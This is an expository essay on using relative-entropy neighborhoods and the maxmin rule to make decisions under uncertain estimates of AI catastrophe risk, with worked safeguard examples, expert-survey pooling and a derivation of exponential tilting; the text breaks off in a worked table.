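# Relative-entropy neighborhoods around a reference estimate of AI risk

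## Sets of probabilities, expert hulls and relative entropy

A relative-entropy neighborhood is the set of probability distributions within a chosen relative entropy of a reference distribution. Relative entropy is a quantity from information theory that measures how far one distribution departs from another. Decision makers use such a set when they have a best estimate of a probability but do not trust it enough to act on it alone. They compare the available acts across the set, usually focusing on the distribution under which each act looks worst.

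People who have studied the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) give probabilities of a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, that differ by more than a factor of ten, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. A government or company that still has to decide what to do can use one probability or a set of them. If it uses a set, it needs a way to build the set and a rule for making decisions with it. Engineers, economists and statisticians have long used relative-entropy neighborhoods as such sets. No published study appears to have applied one to AI catastrophe, so the payoffs, probabilities and radii in the worked examples are illustrations.

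### Acting on a single probability

The textbook rule is to choose the act with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of the losses in every possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would bring a loss of 100 units, and that a safeguard with a loss of 12 units would rule it out. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.10, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10, so a decision maker following the rule goes without it. At 0.15 the expected loss is 15, so the decision maker adopts the safeguard. The choice changes at 0.12, which is well inside the range over which informed people disagree about AI.

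In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, a review written for statisticians, Watson and Holmes (2015) identify the rule's main weakness as its assumption that the probabilities are perfectly precise. An older remedy, Abraham Wald's minimax rule of 1950, ignores probabilities and selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that act is the safeguard, since 12 is less than 100, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Watson and Holmes object that Wald's rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence on how plausible the bad outcomes are.

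### The maxmin rule

A middle course starts from an observation about betting. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds red and black balls in a ratio unknown to the bettor. Ellsberg questioned people informally, and most did not care which color they bet on but preferred the known urn for either color. No single probability fits both choices. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Some people kept their preferences even after seeing the conflict, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility.

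Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offered the explanation that the bettor knows too little about the second urn to form one probability, so he considers a set of them and chooses the bet whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. This is called the maxmin rule. If the set includes every possible ratio of colors, a $100 bet on either color from the unknown urn has a lowest expected payoff of zero, compared with $50 for the known urn. In terms of losses, the rule is to choose the act whose highest expected loss is lowest.

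Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Most are standard, such as the requirement that the ranking of acts be complete and transitive. The two distinctive ones are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence means that a preference between two acts does not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure prospect. Uncertainty aversion means that someone indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. The unknown urn shows why this is reasonable. A bettor who tosses a fair coin to pick the color has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so mixing is a hedge. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks acts as the maxmin rule would, for some closed and convex set of probabilities. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) The theorem does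 not specify which distributions belong in the set.

In the safeguard example, suppose the decision maker regards every probability of catastrophe from 0.05 to 0.15 as reasonable. The highest expected loss without the safeguard is 15, so the maxmin rule favors the safeguard. But if the right probability is 0.10, the decision maker spends 12 units to avoid an expected loss of 10.

Ellsberg has an exasperated defender of Savage object that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so considering them again counts them twice. The conservative chooser replies that he knows how little his best estimate rests on. He would bet pennies on it, but when the stakes are high he prefers acts whose expected value does not depend much on which of the reasonable distributions is right. Ellsberg conceded that this rationale was not "uniquely compelling" and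 thought the same of the arguments against it. The reply seems strongest where evidence is thin and opinion divided, and Ellsberg's list of signs of high ambiguity includes cases "where expressed expectations of different individuals differ widely", as they do for AI catastrophe.

Ellsberg's rule was milder than maxmin. It scores an act by ρ times its expectation under the best estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expectation over the reasonable set, where ρ is the decision maker's confidence in the estimate. With a best estimate of 0.10 and a worst case of 0.15, going without the safeguard has a weighted loss of 10ρ + 15(1 − ρ), and the rule favors the safeguard when ρ is below 0.6. Ellsberg also saw that rules of this family often favor existing practice over innovation, because people usually know the odds of what they already do. The safeguard avoids that bias only because its cost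 is assumed to be certain, and a safeguard with uncertain side effects might not avoid it.

### Two ways to build the set

One way to fill the gap in the theorem is to ask experts. The expert hull consists of the experts' distributions and all weighted averages of them. For a yes/no event, it is the interval from the lowest answer to the highest, so three experts who answer 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 produce a hull from 0.02 to 0.30. Adding the averages makes the set convex but never changes the worst case for a given act, because expected loss is linear in the probabilities and therefore reaches its maximum at one of the experts' distributions.

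The hull needs no judgment about how much to distrust anyone, but its bounds depend entirely on the most extreme answers. If a thousand people have given answers below 0.99 and one more person answers 0.99, the top of the hull rises to 0.99, while the average moves by less than 0.001.

The other way starts from one distribution, the reference estimate, and includes every distribution close to it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe a decision maker who has only one fully specified model, regards it as an approximation, and surrounds it with a "cloud" of other models without writing any of them down. They set a limit η on relative entropy from the approximating model and use all the distributions within that limit as Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of probabilities. This set is a relative-entropy ball of radius η. The ball is centered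 on the best estimate, which has no special role in the maxmin rule alone. Using the ball also requires a value for η, and experts' survey answers do not determine how far from the reference the decision maker should look.

### Relative entropy

Write p for the reference distribution and q for an alternative. The relative entropy of q from p, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under q of the logarithm of q/p. For an event that either happens or does not, with probability p under the reference and q under the alternative, it has two terms:

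D(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Relative entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For a reference of 0.10 and an alternative of 0.15, the first term is 0.15 × ln(1.5) = 0.15 × 0.4055 = 0.0608. The second term is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) = 0.85 × (−0.0572) = −0.0486. Their sum is about 0.012 nats.

That number can be interpreted as a difference in forecasting scores. Suppose that events of some kind happen 15 percent of the time, and that one forecaster always gives them a probability of 10 percent while another always gives 15 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for each forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The first forecaster's penalty is on average 0.012 nats higher per forecast, so the expected gap would take about eighty forecasts to reach one nat. The two probabilities are therefore hard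 to tell apart from data, even though they lead to opposite decisions about the safeguard.

Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it changes when the two distributions trade places:

| Alternative q | D(q‖0.10), reference second | D(0.10‖q), reference first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 0.30 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
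| 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 2.303 | infinite |

Relative entropy is asymmetric because it is an average weighted by the first distribution. An outcome that is impossible under the first distribution adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is under the second, but an outcome that is possible under the first and impossible under the second makes the sum infinite.

The usual ball contains every q with D(q||p) ≤ η, where the reference p is the second argument. Watson and Holmes call this perhaps the more natural choice, since D(q||p) is the expected penalty, in logarithmic score, for using the approximate model p when outcomes follow q. This choice also gives the worst-case distribution a simple form, an exponential tilting of p that shifts probability toward outcomes with high losses.

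A ball of radius 0.0122 around 0.10 runs from about 0.057 to 0.15. It extends further upward than downward because a step toward zero is a larger proportional change than the same step away from it. A radius of zero leaves only the reference, and the maxmin rule then reduces to minimizing expected loss. At 2.303 nats the ball contains every probability from 0 to 1, and the rule becomes Wald's pessimistic one. The example began with these two rules, and radii between zero and 2.303 nats give intermediate degrees of pessimism.

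### Origins in control engineering and statistics

The relative-entropy ball comes from control engineering. Engineers design a controller, such as an autopilot, from a mathematical model of the machine, and the model is never exactly right. The control theorist Petersen defines robustness as a control system's ability to keep performing adequately when the machine's behavior varies and the designer's model contains errors.

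In the classical problem, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, the best controller does not depend on how large the noise is. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the average cost with the average of an exponential function of the cost. This gives large costs far more weight and makes the best controller depend on the size of the noise. Jacobson also showed that the controllers for two such problems are the same as the solutions of two games without randomness, one cooperative and one noncooperative. A designer can therefore replace random noise with an opponent who chooses the most damaging disturbances. Peter Whittle extended the theory and, as Watson and Holmes recount, showed that if the variance available to this opponent is bounded, engineers can still compute the best response with standard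 recursive algorithms.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent trace the prominence of relative entropy in control theory to Jacobson, Whittle, and Petersen and his coauthors, who were reacting to the habit of treating shocks as independent, normal and zero on average. They brought the idea into economics, and in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001) they built models in which both private agents and policy makers recognize that their models are approximations. This work keeps the malevolent opponent as a device for calculation, and nobody has to believe he exists. His best move against a policy gives a lower bound on that policy's performance within the ball.

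Statisticians independently developed a similar idea, which is to specify a working model as well as time and ability allow and then study how the conclusions change as one departs from it. Watson and Holmes date this idea to papers that Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good published in 1952. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, thought it important to know "what happens changing in a reasonable neighbourhood the assumed initial opinion". Robust Bayesian statistics grew from these ideas, including its Gamma-minimax rule, which minimizes the highest expected loss over a class of prior distributions.

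Good's followers also ask whether a sensible person could hold the worst-case distribution. Hansen and Sargent agree that it deserves inspection but warn against reading it as a belief, since it changes with the decision maker's losses and the available acts. In the safeguard example, someone who goes without the safeguard and fears the 0.15 probability of catastrophe at the edge of the ball does not therefore believe that the probability is 0.15.

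Robust Bayesians mostly took the statistical model as given and varied the prior, meaning the initial probabilities on the model's unknown parameters, while the control engineers distrusted the model itself.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Hansen and Sargent use this difference to classify uncertainty into three kinds. Risk is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about what weights to put on alternative models. Misspecification means the models themselves give flawed probabilities, in ways the decision maker cannot specify.

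Suppose one model of AI development gives catastrophe a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.18. Weighting them equally produces a reference estimate of 0.10. Risk is the uncertainty that remains if one of the models is right, such as whether catastrophe occurs when its probability is 0.18. Ambiguity is doubt about the equal weights. Misspecification is the possibility that both models are wrong, perhaps because they omit the same route to catastrophe or the same protective institution. The correct probability then might not equal any weighted average of 0.02 and 0.18.

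An expert hull fully represents ambiguity but does not represent misspecification. If each expert holds a different model, the hull runs from 0.02 to 0.18 and covers every way of weighting the models. It assumes that the truth is some mixture of what the experts believe, so anything they all miss is also missing from the hull.

A decision maker can draw a relative-entropy ball around the weights on the models or around the probability of catastrophe itself, but only the second ball allows for misspecification. A ball around the weights with a radius of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, is large enough to put all the weight on the second model, yet the probability of catastrophe still cannot exceed 0.18. A ball around the probability itself has no such ceiling, and any radius above about 0.03 nats admits probabilities higher than either model gives.

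These two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a 2023 journal article with almost the same title as the later chapter, Hansen and Sargent examined axioms that other economists had framed with robust control in mind. They showed that when a model's unknown parameters serve as the states of the world, those axioms express doubt about priors, not the worry that had motivated robust control. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and coauthors later developed an extension that accommodates both doubts.

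Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are bare probabilities, with no list of models and weights behind them. Putting a relative-entropy ball around such a number resembles a proposal by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain, which Hansen and Sargent discuss, to average over the models first and then guard against error in the resulting distribution. This is convenient and may be all that the data allow, but it uses one radius for both doubt about the models and doubt about their weights. Hansen and Sargent prefer to set the strength of each separately, and they find a common setting too constraining for many problems.

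A ball also does not cover every kind of misspecification. As the table shows for the case with the reference in second place, relative entropy can be finite when an alternative rules out something the reference allows. It is infinite when an alternative allows something the reference rules out, so an outcome with zero probability under the reference has zero probability throughout the ball, whatever the radius. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, the same restriction means that an alternative model can change the average direction in which a process drifts but not its volatility. The problem does not arise for a single yes/no event at 0.10, but it does once the reference divides catastrophe into kinds, because the reference must then give a positive probability to each kind that the decision maker wants the ball to cover.

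## Choosing the reference estimate

At the same radius, the maxmin rule can give opposite advice from two different reference estimates. The safeguard in the earlier example costs 12 units and prevents a loss of 100, so the rule recommends it once the ball includes a probability of at least 0.12. That requires a radius of only 0.002 nats from a reference of 0.10, but 0.12 nats, more than fifty times as much, from a reference of 0.02. From 0.14, the rule recommends the safeguard even at a radius of zero. People who study AI risk have given all three estimates and many others, partly because they were estimating different things.

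### The event and the horizon

Popular discussion uses "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", which Harford (2026) mocks as a made-up number in *The problem with P(doom)*. A reference estimate needs at least a date and an event that can clearly be judged to have happened or not. Three sets of survey results from 2026 differ in both the event and the date.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the Institute chose 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute also surveys the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the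 start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34.1 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The attendees were leaders and thinkers in the field, so most had presumably already concluded that the risk was serious enough to devote a career to.

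Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts through invitations, referrals and an open self-nomination form, and required either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers at banks, staff of government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers among the experts. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, considering a five-year period. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a collapse of democratic norms. The highest average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

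| Survey | Event | Horizon | Central answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 5% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause unspecified | 2100 | median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | mean 21.5% |

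The Delphi figure is about seventy times LEAP's 0.3 percent for 2030, but most of the gap seems to come from the difference in threshold rather than from disagreement between the panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the same survey, LEAP's median expert gave 62 percent to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts also put the chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 15 percent for the next five years, which is not far from the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent.

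The gap between LEAP and the summit is harder to explain. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, and a slow decline to extinction might never kill a tenth of humanity within five years, so neither event includes the other. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent and thought disempowerment considerably more likely. But the two groups also had different members, and nobody asked both the same question, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from who was asked.

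A decision maker should start by identifying the event that would cause the loss. LEAP's question about deaths is the wrong one for a safeguard against permanent loss of human control, however carefully the Institute chose its panel. The Delphi results cannot supply the probability of at least one AI catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for it. The estimates were at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks, but they cannot be added because the risks overlap and probably occur together.

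The horizon should match the period that the act affects. If risk is spread evenly within each period, LEAP's medians imply an annual risk of about 0.07 percent until 2030, 0.09 percent from then until 2050 and 0.06 percent for the rest of the century. On these figures, a safeguard that works for five years and then lapses prevents about 0.3 percentage points of risk. Using the cumulative figure for 2100 would overstate its benefit more than fifteenfold.

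### Scenarios and policies

A single probability for 2100 averages over very different courses of AI development. The Institute also asked LEAP's experts for probabilities that assume a particular course. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability of the catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts it at 10 percent. The corresponding probabilities for 2050 are 1 and 5 percent.

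A reference has to name its scenario or weight the scenarios. The weighted version is the sum, over scenarios, of each scenario's probability multiplied by the probability of catastrophe within it. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, gave shares of 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for a moderate scenario in between. With these weights, a figure of 4.4 percent under moderate progress would reproduce the unconditional 5 percent:

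0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%

The 4.4 is only a rough back-calculation. Medians do not have to combine in this way, because the median expert may be different under each scenario.

The shares are flawed because they are forecasts of a panel's votes, not probabilities of the scenarios. The Institute asked what percentage of panelists at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23 percent of the panel to vote that it was. The Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, then corrected the wording after a reader objected.

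They are probably also out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. If a decision maker responds by moving the weights to 50 percent rapid, 40 percent moderate and 10 percent slow, the reference rises from 5 to about 7 percent. That is a modest change considering how far the weights moved. No choice of weights can raise the reference above 10 percent, the estimate for the riskiest scenario.

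Averaging makes sense when the decision maker has to act before knowing which scenario will occur. Someone who can wait, or who can write a policy that takes effect only if progress is rapid, does better to keep a separate reference for each scenario. So does a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because its choice changes the scenarios' weights. But the difference between 10 and 2 percent is only a rough guide to what slowing down would achieve, because a world where progress stalls for technical reasons may differ in many ways from one where a treaty stops it.

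Forecasts also depend on what forecasters expect governments and companies to do. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10 percent threshold because they expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. Their probabilities are already lower because of those expected safeguards, so a regulator who treats such a figure as the risk without the safeguard counts part of the protection twice and undervalues the rule under consideration. The experts in the Delphi study gave two estimates, which avoids this problem. For dangerous capabilities, their average was 21.5 percent if nobody adds new measures against AI risk and 12 percent if organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The higher figure is the better reference for someone still deciding whether to make those efforts. However, Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single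 sentence, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

### Pooling several experts

The ball needs a single center, even when the experts have answered the same question. At the summit, the choice between median and mean alone moved the result by nine percentage points. One way to choose a center is to take the distribution that is closest to the experts' distributions on average, as measured by relative entropy. Because relative entropy is asymmetric, this produces two different pools, one for each direction.

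Let p₁ to pₙ be the experts' distributions, r a candidate for the pool, and m the arithmetic mean of the experts. First measure closeness with the expert in first place, as D(pᵢ||r). Since ln(pᵢ/r) equals ln(pᵢ/m) + ln(m/r), averaging over the experts gives

average of D(pᵢ||r) = average of D(pᵢ||m) + D(m||r)

Only the last term depends on r. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when r equals m. The arithmetic mean is therefore the pool with the smallest average D(expert||pool).

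Now put the pool in first place. For each outcome, multiply the experts' probabilities together and take the nth root, then divide by the sum Z of these roots over all outcomes so that the results add to one. This is the normalized geometric mean, g, and

average of D(r||pᵢ) = D(r||g) − ln Z

Z does not depend on r, so the average D(pool||expert) is smallest when r equals g. For a yes/no event, a quicker way to find g is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability.

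If three experts estimate the probability at 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the arithmetic mean is 0.14. The geometric mean of their odds (0.0204, 0.1111 and 0.4286) is 0.099, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. If the safeguard is worth adopting above a probability of 0.12, a decision maker who minimizes expected loss adopts it when using the arithmetic mean but not when using the geometric mean of odds.

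The arithmetic mean fits the usual ball better because the ball measures D(q||p), the divergence of an alternative q from the reference p. If we treat each expert's answer as an alternative q, setting p to the arithmetic mean minimizes the average divergence. In the example, the average divergence is 0.060 nats with a reference of 0.14 and 0.074 nats with a reference of 0.09.

The two rules differ most when an expert answers zero. If the answers are 0, 0.10 and 0.30, the arithmetic mean is 0.13 and the geometric pool is zero. Even a single zero among a thousand answers makes the geometric pool zero, because D(pool||expert) is infinite whenever the pool gives positive probability to something the expert rules out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, seven participants gave exactly zero for human extinction from AI by 2100. Field (2025), in *Why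 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 50 percent, and the geometric pool is zero if LeCun's estimate is exactly zero.

An analyst can replace the zero with a tiny number, but the pooled estimate then depends heavily on which number the analyst chooses. In the example with three experts, one in a million yields a geometric pool of 0.36 percent, and one in a billion yields 0.036 percent. It is hard to believe that anyone can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

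Geometric pooling still has advantages. An arithmetic mean mostly reflects the high answers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which a concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a skeptical group gave 0.12 percent. Treating each group as one expert, the arithmetic mean is 10.1 percent, and it would fall only to 10.0 percent if the skeptics had said one in a million. The geometric pool is 1.7 percent and would fall much more with the same change.

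The geometric pool also handles new evidence more consistently. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, it doubles the pooled odds, so pooling before or after the update gives the same result. With arithmetic pooling the order matters. Doubling the odds for the pooled probability of 0.14 gives a probability of 0.246, while doubling each of the three experts' odds and then averaging their probabilities gives 0.228. Still, the zero problem seems to me a decisive reason in practice not to use the geometric pool as the center of a ball, and a decision maker who prefers it should at least check for zeros first.

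The median, which LEAP reports, does not minimize relative entropy in either direction, but it is practical because a few answers of 0% or 99% barely change it. However, it works only for a single number. If the reference estimate divides catastrophe into several kinds, the medians for those kinds may not add up to the median for the total, or sum to one with the median for no catastrophe.

### Weights, and the case against pooling

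Both results carry over to weighted pools, in which some experts count for more. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe on LEAP's scale by 2100 at 2.13 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. An arithmetic pool of the two can fall anywhere between those figures, and equal weights give 7.1 percent. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers some support for equal weights, since the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But those questions covered several topics besides AI, and Todd found that the experts did better on AI progress. Neither finding shows which group is better at judging events late in the century.

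Weighting experts by knowledge is no easier. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those he contacted, and found two clusters of belief, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety, while the most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Giving more weight to either kind of knowledge would therefore favor one of the clusters.

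*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) gives an argument for not pooling at all. It considers a planner who must act on behalf of people with different beliefs, all of which the planner fears are misspecified. Under the paper's assumptions, the planner adopts one person's belief and never a mixture, because each person's model is at least a worked-out account of how the world operates, whereas a mixture, such as the 50 percent midway between Yampolskiy and LeCun, is a "statistical artifact" that nobody holds. Pooling becomes possible again under stricter conditions, which require that people have different tastes, that some share at least one belief, and that each person's set of beliefs is a ball around a reference. The planner's belief is then a weighted average of the centers, with more weight given to people with smaller balls, who are more confident in their models.

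The objection is weaker against a pool of bare survey answers, which have no models behind them to preserve. When the experts fall into clusters with distinct accounts of AI, a decision maker can run the analysis once from each cluster's estimate. If the same act is best each time, the choice of pool does not matter.

### Causal models and base rates

One can also build the reference estimate from parts instead of asking people for the final number. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six propositions, each conditional on the earlier ones. As a shorter example, suppose the probability is 0.8 that people build highly capable AI agents, 0.4 that some of these agents are then misaligned, 0.4 that the misaligned agents then do great damage, and 0.8 that humanity then cannot recover. Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of about 0.10.

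When the reference estimate is built from separate steps, two people who disagree about the total can find the step they disagree on, and evidence about one step changes the total in a definite way. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a related method in which experts build simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events showing the probability of each event given those that lead to it. They turned the events into forecasting questions and chose the ones whose answers would be most informative about AI risk.

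The drawback is that small errors multiply. Raising each of the four probabilities by 0.1 doubles the product to 0.20, and lowering each by 0.1 cuts it to 0.04. The conditional probabilities are also harder to judge than they look. At a workshop on a software version of Carlsmith's argument, participants noted that even if alignment is hard, some developers may have aligned systems available for defense, so an estimate of the chance of great damage has to average over cases with and without them. They also noted that people who detect misalignment may decide not to deploy the system. Finally, a chain about power-seeking AI systems omits catastrophes that arise without any such system, for instance from social changes too rapid for institutions to manage, and each omission biases the total downward.

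For a yes/no decision, the extra detail does not change the range of total probabilities in a ball. If the total is 0.10, a ball of a given radius contains the same totals around the chain as around the single number, because changing the total requires the least relative entropy when the proportions of its parts stay fixed. The detail becomes useful when different kinds of catastrophe carry different losses, or when a safeguard stops only some of them.

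A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, avoids speculation about mechanisms. It also addresses the common worry that arguments for AI risk are long and abstract, and that such arguments have often turned out wrong in ways nobody noticed beforehand. The workshop participants suggested giving such outside evidence as much weight as the model. Base rates work reasonably well for low thresholds. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already exceeded the lower figure every year.

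For the largest catastrophes, an estimate based on past frequency depends almost entirely on which period one counts. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every annual probability as equally likely. After n years without the event, it gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that the event will occur at least once in the next m years. If one counts the 70 years since AI research began, the probability of an AI catastrophe in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 74/145, or 51 percent. If one counts the roughly 300,000 years that humans have survived all dangers, it is 0.025 percent. Neither period contains much time with highly capable AI, so neither figure is a credible reference by itself. A causal model seems the better starting point when a decision depends on the kind of catastrophe, and a pool of survey estimates seems better when it depends only on the total probability.

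### Outcomes with probability zero

All of these methods can assign an outcome zero probability, and every distribution in the ball then also assigns it zero, whatever the radius. A decision maker who widens the ball out of concern about unknown dangers may therefore still exclude them.

A reference estimate can assign zero probability to an outcome for ordinary reasons. When experts' estimates are pooled geometrically, a zero from one expert makes the pooled probability zero. The raw frequency of AI catastrophes so far is zero, so a reference set to that frequency is zero too. A causal model gives no probability to a route that its builders did not think of, and a reference that assumes slow progress rules out rapid progress.

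The problem arises only when the reference gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Raising an outcome's probability to 1 percent requires a radius of 0.014 nats if the reference gives it one in a thousand, 0.08 nats at one in a million and 0.22 nats at one in a trillion. The required radius grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. Giving an outcome some positive probability therefore matters far more than getting that small probability right, though a factor of a thousand still makes a difference when the radius is small.

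The usual way to avoid giving unlisted outcomes zero probability is to add a residual category, such as "catastrophe by some other route", with a small positive probability. Pooling experts' estimates arithmetically also helps, because an outcome then has positive probability if any expert gives it one. The decision maker must also assign a loss to the residual category, which is difficult because nobody has described what it contains. One option is to use the loss for the worst listed catastrophe.

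The reference in the safeguard example also contains a zero, because it gives catastrophe no probability when the safeguard is in place. The expected loss with the safeguard therefore stays at 12 however large the ball is, while the worst case without it rises toward 100. A larger radius favors the safeguard more, simply because the reference doesn't allow for its failure. If the reference instead gives failure a probability of 0.005, the expected loss with the safeguard is 12.5, and a larger radius raises the worst case for both acts.

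## Finding the worst case within a fixed radius

To apply the maxmin rule to a relative-entropy ball, a decision maker needs to know each act's highest expected loss within the ball. This doesn't require searching the ball's infinitely many distributions, because the worst one always has the same form. The decision maker can construct it by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential function of the loss and rescaling the results to add to one.

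### Deriving the worst case

Suppose an act has a loss Lᵢ in outcome i, and the reference gives that outcome a probability pᵢ. The problem is to choose probabilities qᵢ that

maximize Σ qᵢLᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ η and Σ qᵢ = 1

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Write 1/λ for the multiplier on relative entropy and μ for the one on the sum of the probabilities, and combine everything into one expression:

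Σ qᵢLᵢ − (1/λ)[Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − η] − μ[Σ qᵢ − 1]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

Lᵢ − (1/λ)[ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = λLᵢ − (1 + λμ). The term in brackets is the same for every outcome, so it only rescales the probabilities. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities add to one gives the worst case:

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(λLᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ exp(λLⱼ)

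This is exponential tilting. Hansen and Sargent take the same steps with utilities in place of losses, so their exponent has a minus sign.

Watson and Holmes prove that the solution is unique, and a regrouping of terms like the one in their proof shows why. Call the tilted distribution q*. For any distribution q,

λ × (expected loss under q) = D(q||p) + ln Z − D(q||q*)

Inside the ball, the first term on the right is at most η, and the last term lowers the total unless q equals q*. So if q* is exactly η from the reference, every other distribution in the ball has a lower expected loss.

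It remains to find the λ that places q* on the edge of the ball. Putting q* into the same equation gives the condition

λ × (expected loss under q*) − ln Z = η

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, derive this condition for general distributions, including continuous ones. The left side is zero when λ is zero and rises with λ, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the outcome with the largest loss. If that outcome has a reference probability of 0.02, making it certain takes −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9 nats, and the worst case stays the same at any larger radius.

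Tilting multiplies the odds between two outcomes by exp(λ × the difference in their losses). Adding the same amount to every loss therefore doesn't change the worst-case distribution. Neither does measuring losses in cents instead of dollars, because λ becomes a hundred times smaller.

### An example with two kinds of catastrophe

Suppose the reference gives a recoverable catastrophe a probability of 8 percent and a permanent one 2 percent, with losses of 40 and 100 units. The expected loss is 5.2. At a radius of 0.1 nats, the condition gives a λ of about 0.0172, and the worst case is as follows:

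| Outcome | Loss | Reference | Multiplied by | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0 | 90% | 0.85 | 76.9% |
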